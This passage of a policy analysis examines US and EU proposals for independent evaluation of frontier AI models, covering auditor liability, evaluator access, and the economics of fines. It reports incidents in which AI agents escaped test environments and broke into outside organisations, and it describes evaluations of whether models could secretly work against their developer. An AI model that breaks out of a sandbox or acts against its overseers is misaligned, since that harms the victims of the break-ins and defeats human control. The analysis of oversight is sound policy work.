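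The Gujarat auditors could lose their certification too, but the threat had little force because hardly anyone checked their readings. The bill lets the Under Secretary order an assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings. Doing this for one assessment in five, chosen at random, would bring the system closer to the one that worked in Gujarat.

The bill sets stricter payment rules for the auditors who review large developers each year than for verification organisations. It bans financial interests between an auditor and its client, as well as payments that depend on the audit's result. For verification organisations, it leaves conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary. Those rules will have to account for organisations that must be independent of the AI industry but may earn nearly all their income from it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress,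 would report every year on whether the verification organisations were independent and whether there were enough of them.

### Near-immunity from lawsuits

A licensed organisation would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. People could sue it only for death or serious injury, not for destroyed property, and they would have to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that its wilful misconduct had caused the harm. The definition of wilful misconduct comes from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products.

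The argument for giving assessors some protection from liability is reasonable. Suppose an assessor earns $5 million a year from a developer and faces a one-in-1,000 annual chance of a $10 billion claim. Its expected annual liability is $10 million, twice its income, and probably no insurer would cover the full claim. Without protection, careful organisations might refuse the work. Victims could still sue the developer, which the immunity doesn't cover.

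But this immunity would also protect an assessor that carelessly overlooked an obvious danger. The assessor might lose its licence, but only after the disaster, and until then its client would probably prefer a favourable report. Victims would also find misconduct hard to prove, because the assessor could ask the court to dismiss the case before they could demand its documents.

Capping assessors' liability would be better than giving them near-immunity. If the cap for gross negligence were ten times the annual fee, the assessor in the example could owe up to $50 million. That is enough to encourage care, and an insurer might well cover it.

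### Government capacity

A government evaluator has no client to please, but it needs enough staff. In the earlier example, an agency reviewing 20 models a year needed about 25 people for 30-day reviews and 74 for 90-day reviews. If each person cost $400,000 a year in salary and overheads, the agency would spend about $10 million a year on staff for the 30-day reviews or $30 million for the 90-day reviews, before paying for computing.

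Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). At the assumed cost, even 30-day reviews would leave nothing in that budget for research or drafting standards.

A bill from Obernolte would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25, 2026. The committee's version authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which would cover the 30-day reviews but not the 90-day ones. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, but withdrew his amendment, saying nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress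 would still have to provide the money in a separate law.

UK AISI has sometimes lacked access rather than skill. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) credits it with "immense technical expertise", but to verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards it needed a working copy of the final version and enough time to test it before release, rather than a bigger budget.

The NSA, which Gottheimer and Lawler would put in charge of American reviews, has more security specialists. It would still need people who understand AI models and would compete with developers and private evaluators to hire them.

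### Access and secrets

Evaluators need access to the model, both with and without its safeguards, and to the developer's internal records. Records of how the developer's staff use the model can show whether a fault found in testing also occurs in real work.

Staff can explain what the records leave out, such as why the company abandoned a test or which warnings managers ignored. Evaluators then need time to follow up what they learn. An evaluator that receives 10,000 pages of records two days before release doesn't have enough time to use them.

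The FRONTIER Act would give verification organisations timely access to unredacted records, personnel and systems whenever they reasonably needed it. Any security rules a developer imposed would have to be narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Yearly auditors could face tighter rules, such as having to read documents on the company's premises without taking copies. If a developer materially limited a verification organisation's access, the organisation would have to describe the limit in its report.

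The developer would publish a redacted version of the report. If federal or state officials thought a redaction was too broad, they could ask the Under Secretary to review it against the full text.

Evaluators can often run their tests on the developer's computers, so they don't need to take away the model's weights, which are the most valuable secrets. But evaluators also have to keep their test questions secret from the developer. The two sides could use a sealed system that neither can copy from, though someone would have to check that it was sealed.

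### The risk of outside tests

OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had gone beyond their intended boundaries during cyber tests run by two outside partners. The models had internet access in both cases, because Irregular, a private company that tests AI models' hacking skills, had misconfigured its test environment, and because UK AISI had switched access on deliberately. OpenAI attributed the incidents to the test set-ups combined with the models' growing capabilities. A gap in an evaluator's set-up that was harmless with last year's model may therefore be dangerous with a newer one.

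Claude's break-ins at three organisations also started in test environments that were supposed to be sealed, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Each additional evaluator given an unguarded model adds another place from which it could escape. If five evaluators each have a 2% chance of an escape in a year, the chance of at least one is about 10%. Developers have had similar accidents in their own tests, so excluding outside evaluators would not solve the problem. A better rule would allow the most dangerous tests only in a few inspected facilities, where staff watch the tests and can cut off the model immediately.

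The FRONTIER Act's immunity is particularly hard to justify when a verification organisation's own test causes the harm. The wording would apparently protect the organisation from negligence claims if its careless test let a model cause a catastrophe. It would probably not protect the organisation after a smaller break-in, because the immunity covers only catastrophic risks. Congress should exclude harm caused by an organisation's own tests from the immunity.

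### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could observe a model during training, talk to staff and follow decisions about its release. Besides testing models, they could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, as an auditor would.

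Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year, ten times what Obernolte's bill would authorise for CAISI.

Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now, although it thinks funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting out minimum conditions for independence, including that evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with frontier developers. According to Tom's Guide, Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture therefore seems to fail that condition,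 and it might also struggle to get a licence under the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic is also discussing embedded work with METR, which would cover its own costs. David Sacks doubts that METR is independent, pointing to its links with people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. According to METR, neither AI companies nor their executives fund its work. Central funding would not remove such personal ties, which are hard to avoid in so small a field.

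On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data. The table is based on the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
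| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model conduct | Six weeks; may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
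| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack and can talk only to some of its staff, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI presents the work as a first phase, so later agreements may go further.

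Under Apollo's terms for publishing its findings, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not a conclusion that is merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its report. But Apollo cannot publish something an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee described a manager ignoring a warning and OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could tell readers only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

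Employees may also be reluctant to talk to evaluators. Weeks before the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious. A law that gives evaluators access to staff should also protect employees who answer their questions honestly.

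Goodfire has commercial ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* relays a report that OpenAI had discussed buying the company for more than $5 billion, and that Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought they could earn more in the long run by staying independent and selling its technology to several developers. These ties matter less while Goodfire is helping OpenAI's researchers find faults, but would be a serious problem if it had to judge whether a model was safe to release.

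## How a requirement could be enforced

Independent evaluators can report that a developer skipped a required test, but only a regulator or a court can punish it. A fine deters a developer that cares only about money if

*q* × *F* > *G*.

Here *G* is what the developer gains by skipping or shortening the test. It includes the money saved on the test and the profit from an earlier release, which is usually much larger. *F* is the fine, and *q* is the chance that the developer pays it. For that to happen, someone has to notice the breach, an official has to bring a case and a court has to agree. If each step has a 50% chance, *q* is 12.5%, and a $100 million fine deters no better than a $12.5 million fine that is certain to be paid.

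A shortened test is harder to detect than a skipped one. A developer that promised four weeks of attacks on a model's safeguards and stopped after one week can still truthfully report that it ran the test, unless the law requires it to state how long the test lasted.

Real developers also worry about embarrassment, and many of their employees would obey the law anyway, so the condition probably understates how many developers would comply. It is most useful for checking whether a fine would influence a developer under heavy pressure to release.

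### Maximum fines

The table applies the main penalties to an imaginary developer with annual revenue of $65 billion, or about $178 million a day. The EU figure comes from Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) and the SB 53 figure from Kodama and Chen. For the two that are still bills, the FRONTIER Act figures come from the US House of Representatives text and the Kill Switch Act figures from Broadband Breakfast.

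| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Effect on the example developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.95 billion, or 11 days' revenue |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.56% of one day's revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, most duties | $1 million per violation per day | 0.56% of daily revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, operating without registration | $10,000 a day | 0.006% of daily revenue |
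| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | 5.6% of daily revenue |
| AI Kill Switch Act, most duties | $2 million a day | 1.1% of daily revenue |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an emergency order | $20 million a day | 11.2% of daily revenue |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, and a court could go higher. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* calls the minimum "high enough to bite even the sector's largest companies". But a year of fines at that rate would cost the example developer $365 million, or about half a percent of its revenue, and it might well treat that as a cost of doing business.

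Flat fines are much harder on small companies. A newcomer with $30 million in annual revenue takes in about $82,000 a day, so a fine of $1 million a day would be about 12 times its daily revenue. A fine set as a percentage of revenue treats the two companies more equally, but it can lag behind revenue when a company grows quickly. The EU's 3% applies to turnover in the preceding financial year, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. If the example developer's revenue had been only $20 billion the year before, its maximum fine would be $600 million.

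### The gain from skipping a 30-day test

Suppose a required test costs $10 million and delays a new model by 30 days. The model would raise the developer's revenue by 10%, and half of the increase would be profit. Each day of delay then costs the developer about $8.9 million in profit, so skipping the test saves it about $277 million. The next table shows, for each fine, the minimum probability of having to pay it that would deter the developer from skipping the test.

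| Fine | Amount | Chance of paying needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| FRONTIER Act, 30 days | $30 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| FRONTIER Act, one year | $365 million | 76% |
| EU AI Act, a tenth of the maximum | $195 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| EU AI Act, the maximum | $1.95 billion | 14% |

These results depend heavily on the value of the model. If the model would raise revenue by only 1%, the developer would gain about $37 million by skipping the test, and 37 days of fines under the FRONTIER Act would cancel that out if the fines were certain to be imposed. If a rival were about to release a similar model, the gain could be far larger than $277 million.

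The fine under the FRONTIER Act also depends on how long a court decides a violation lasted, because the bill treats each day that a violation continues as a separate violation. If a developer releases a model without running a test it committed to in its framework, a prosecutor could argue that the violation continues until the developer runs the test. The developer could reply that it broke the framework once, on release day, and owes $1 million. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence to the bill that specifies when such a violation ends.

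If the example developer had a one-in-four chance of being caught, a fine would have to exceed $1.1 billion, or about 1.7% of the developer's annual revenue, to deter it. That is well within the EU's maximum. Congress could also let courts confiscate the profit from the early release, so officials wouldn't have to estimate the gain in advance.

The fines for defying a stop order have the same weakness. If a flagship model brings in 30% of the developer's revenue, and half of that is profit, it earns about $26.7 million a day, more than the daily fine in either bill. The FRONTIER Act adds up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order, and executives would probably take the prison term much more seriously than the fine.

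### The chance of getting caught

Raising the chance of detection from 5% to 20% has the same effect as quadrupling the fine. Smaller penalties are then enough to deter violations, which makes honest mistakes less costly.

Employees are the people most likely to know that a manager cut a test short. Kodama and Chen point out that all of a developer's employees in California, not only those who work on risk, are protected from retaliation if they report a suspected breach of SB 53 to the authorities. In Europe, employees whose contracts fall under EU law gained similar protection in August 2026, and the AI Office runs an online tool for reports. An employee in Texas may have neither protection. Obernolte's AI Whistleblower Protection Act might close part of this gap, but Broadband Breakfast reports that it went to a House committee in May 2025 and that the committee had not held a session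 to amend and vote on it by late November 2026.

Regulators can also repeat a test themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand as much access to a model as the developer's employees have, including the source code and weights. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the testers did, so that the developer can't learn the test questions. A developer that expects such a check has less reason to run a weak test.

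Enforcement takes people, and the AI Office has few. Forty of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in August, so there is little more than one safety specialist per company.

An official who knows of a breach may still choose not to act. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting state attorneys general sue as well, if they have opted in to receive the reports. But a federal lawsuit over the same violations puts the state's case on hold, and the state can resume it only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could therefore sue it and settle for very little.

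The July text also appears to contain a drafting error. Its list of offences for very large developers includes the subsection that lets state attorneys general opt in, which developers can hardly violate. The list omits the next subsection, which requires developers to keep assessment records for five years. A developer that destroyed those records might escape a fine, and without them prosecutors would struggle to prove that an old test had been too short.

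### Sanctions other than fines

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the US Attorney General or a state attorney general who has opted in could ask a court to make a developer comply with its framework, for instance by running a test it had skipped. Disobeying the order risks further penalties for contempt, so an injunction can work where a developer would simply pay a fine. An injunction comes too late if the court hears the case months after release.

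Losing registration could be a strong sanction, because a large developer cannot legally develop, release or operate a frontier model without it. But the bill's fine for operating unregistered is $10,000 a day, which the example developer earns in about five seconds. The bill also does not explicitly let officials suspend a registration when a developer breaks its other duties. Adding that power would make registration more like a licence, which supporters of light regulation want to avoid.

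Keeping a model off the market costs a developer much more than most fines do. If a fifth of the example developer's revenue came from Europe, losing that market would cost it about $36 million a day. Under its procedural regulation, the Commission can temporarily block a model before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests and the developer appears to have broken the AI Act. A regulator could overuse this power because it is so effective, and blocking a model would also hurt customers who rely on it.

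Personal certification puts a named individual's career at risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the lead partner of a verification organisation must certify that each assessment is accurate, leaves out nothing material and is free of conflicts of interest. The bill sets no fine for a false certificate, although the organisation could lose its licence and general laws against lying to federal officials might apply. The bill doesn't require anyone at the developer to sign. Chief executives of American public companies already certify their financial reports, and Congress could require the same for safety test results. An executive who had to sign would probably ask more questions about how the tests went.

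A government can also refuse to buy from a developer that breaks the rules. If federal contracts brought in 1% of the example developer's revenue, exclusion would cost the developer $650 million a year, almost twice as much as a year of fines at $1 million a day. But the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk shows how easily officials can use procurement to punish a company for something other than a breach. A law should therefore limit exclusion to proven breaches and set a date or condition for ending the exclusion.

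### Foreign developers and published weights

A country's ability to enforce a requirement against a foreign developer depends mostly on whether the developer has sales, staff or assets there. If the developer plans to publish a model's weights, the sanction has to work before publication, because the copies cannot be recalled afterwards.

| Tool | Against a foreign developer | Against published weights |
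|---|---|---|
| Fine | Works if it has sales or assets within reach | May deter publication but recalls nothing |
| Injunction | Works if a court can reach its staff or assets | Can stop the developer but not people with copies |
| Registration | Easy to ignore from abroad | Can delay a developer that has not yet published |
| Loss of market access | Works well against a paid service | Affects hosting companies but not private downloads |
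| Personal certification | Prosecutors may be unable to reach the person who signed | Can deter a false report before publication |
| Whistleblower protection | Depends on the employee's country | Most useful before publication |
| Exclusion from procurement | Works if the developer wants the contracts | Keeps the model out of government systems only |

American developers are foreign in Europe too, and the EU can threaten them with large fines because they want European customers. A Chinese developer that gives away its model weights and earns nothing in Europe has much less to lose.

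### European enforcement so far

The first real test of these powers is in Europe. Before August 2026, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss a developer's safety practices with the company. Since August 2, the European Commission has also been able to demand information, obtain models for evaluation, order corrections and impose fines, but it says the AI Office still regards the dialogues as "a first tool of choice".

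The EU's first regulatory move under the Act was to send information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* on August 26. The requests covered safety, security and training methods.

In October, the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins at other organisations. It asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the requests an investigation, though the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports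 that the Commission received the companies' replies on November 24.

The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The Commission had fined neither company by early December. Proceedings could cause friction with Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

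The companies have a serious legal defence that the AI Act does not cover the incidents. Lawyers disagree about this, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

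A Commission official told the press that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Supporters of that reading can cite Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. The Commission may have an easier case with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, because OpenAI had started to offer it to customers. If the companies win, the Act would have a large gap in its coverage of internal use.

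Before it could fine a company in formal proceedings, the Commission would have to send its preliminary findings, let the company see the evidence and give it at least 21 days to reply. Only outside lawyers and experts hired by the company could see the unredacted file. The case could also end without a fine. According to Lawfare, if a developer offers to change its practices to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and declare that no further action is needed. A binding promise to seal test environments might prevent more harm than a fine if the Commission checked whether the company kept it.

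### Legal challenges in the United States

An American mandate would probably face lawsuits soon after it took effect. Developers could argue that a duty to publish test results forces them to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertisements, the government can generally require a seller to state plain, uncontroversial facts about its services. Courts have been stricter about required statements on contested subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California found that a state law probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

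A developer would have a better compelled-speech case against having to publish its opinion on whether a model's catastrophic risk is acceptable than against having to publish a test result, such as the model's success in two of ten simulated attacks. The test result looks more like a plain fact. A law could therefore require developers to publish what they tested and found, and to send their judgements about risk to the government in confidence. A court might still treat the confidential report as compelled speech, but the developer would not have to defend a controversial opinion in public.

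A duty to hold back a model's weights raises a different free-speech argument. A developer could claim that the weights are a form of expression and that delaying their publication is a prior restraint, an advance ban on speech and the type of restriction American courts distrust most. The government could reply that it is regulating what the model does when someone runs it, regardless of any ideas the weights express. It is unclear which argument would win. Rules for models that users reach through an interface are less exposed to this challenge because they delay a service rather than a publication.

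Due process requires the government to make its rules clear and to hear a company before punishing it. The FRONTIER Act could be challenged as vague, because a developer cannot easily tell whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk or whether a change is "significant". Regulations could make these terms more precise. A developer that broke its own framework would find it harder to argue that the rule was vague, since it wrote the rule.

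Under the FRONTIER Act, federal or state attorneys general would have to sue in court to collect a fine. This avoids the procedural problem in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), where the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for fraud through its own judges, because the defendants had a right to a jury. The Act's emergency orders are more vulnerable to legal challenge, because the Commerce Secretary could issue an order and then choose the official who hears the developer's objections. The Secretary would still have to share all the information behind the order at that hearing and decide within 30 days of the developer's request.

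Developers could also argue that an agency has gone beyond the powers Congress gave it. A statute written for AI models would avoid most of the doubts about the export controls on Fable 5, but only where its wording is clear. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts have not had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The FRONTIER Act is unclear about whether officials may order a developer to fix its model, so a developer would have good reason to challenge such an order.

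Critics could also object that Congress would be handing government power to private verification organisations. The sponsors can answer that these organisations only assess and recommend, while the Under Secretary licenses them and can order a check of their work. That answer would be weaker if the regulations required developers to carry out every recommendation, so officials should probably keep the final decision on corrective action.
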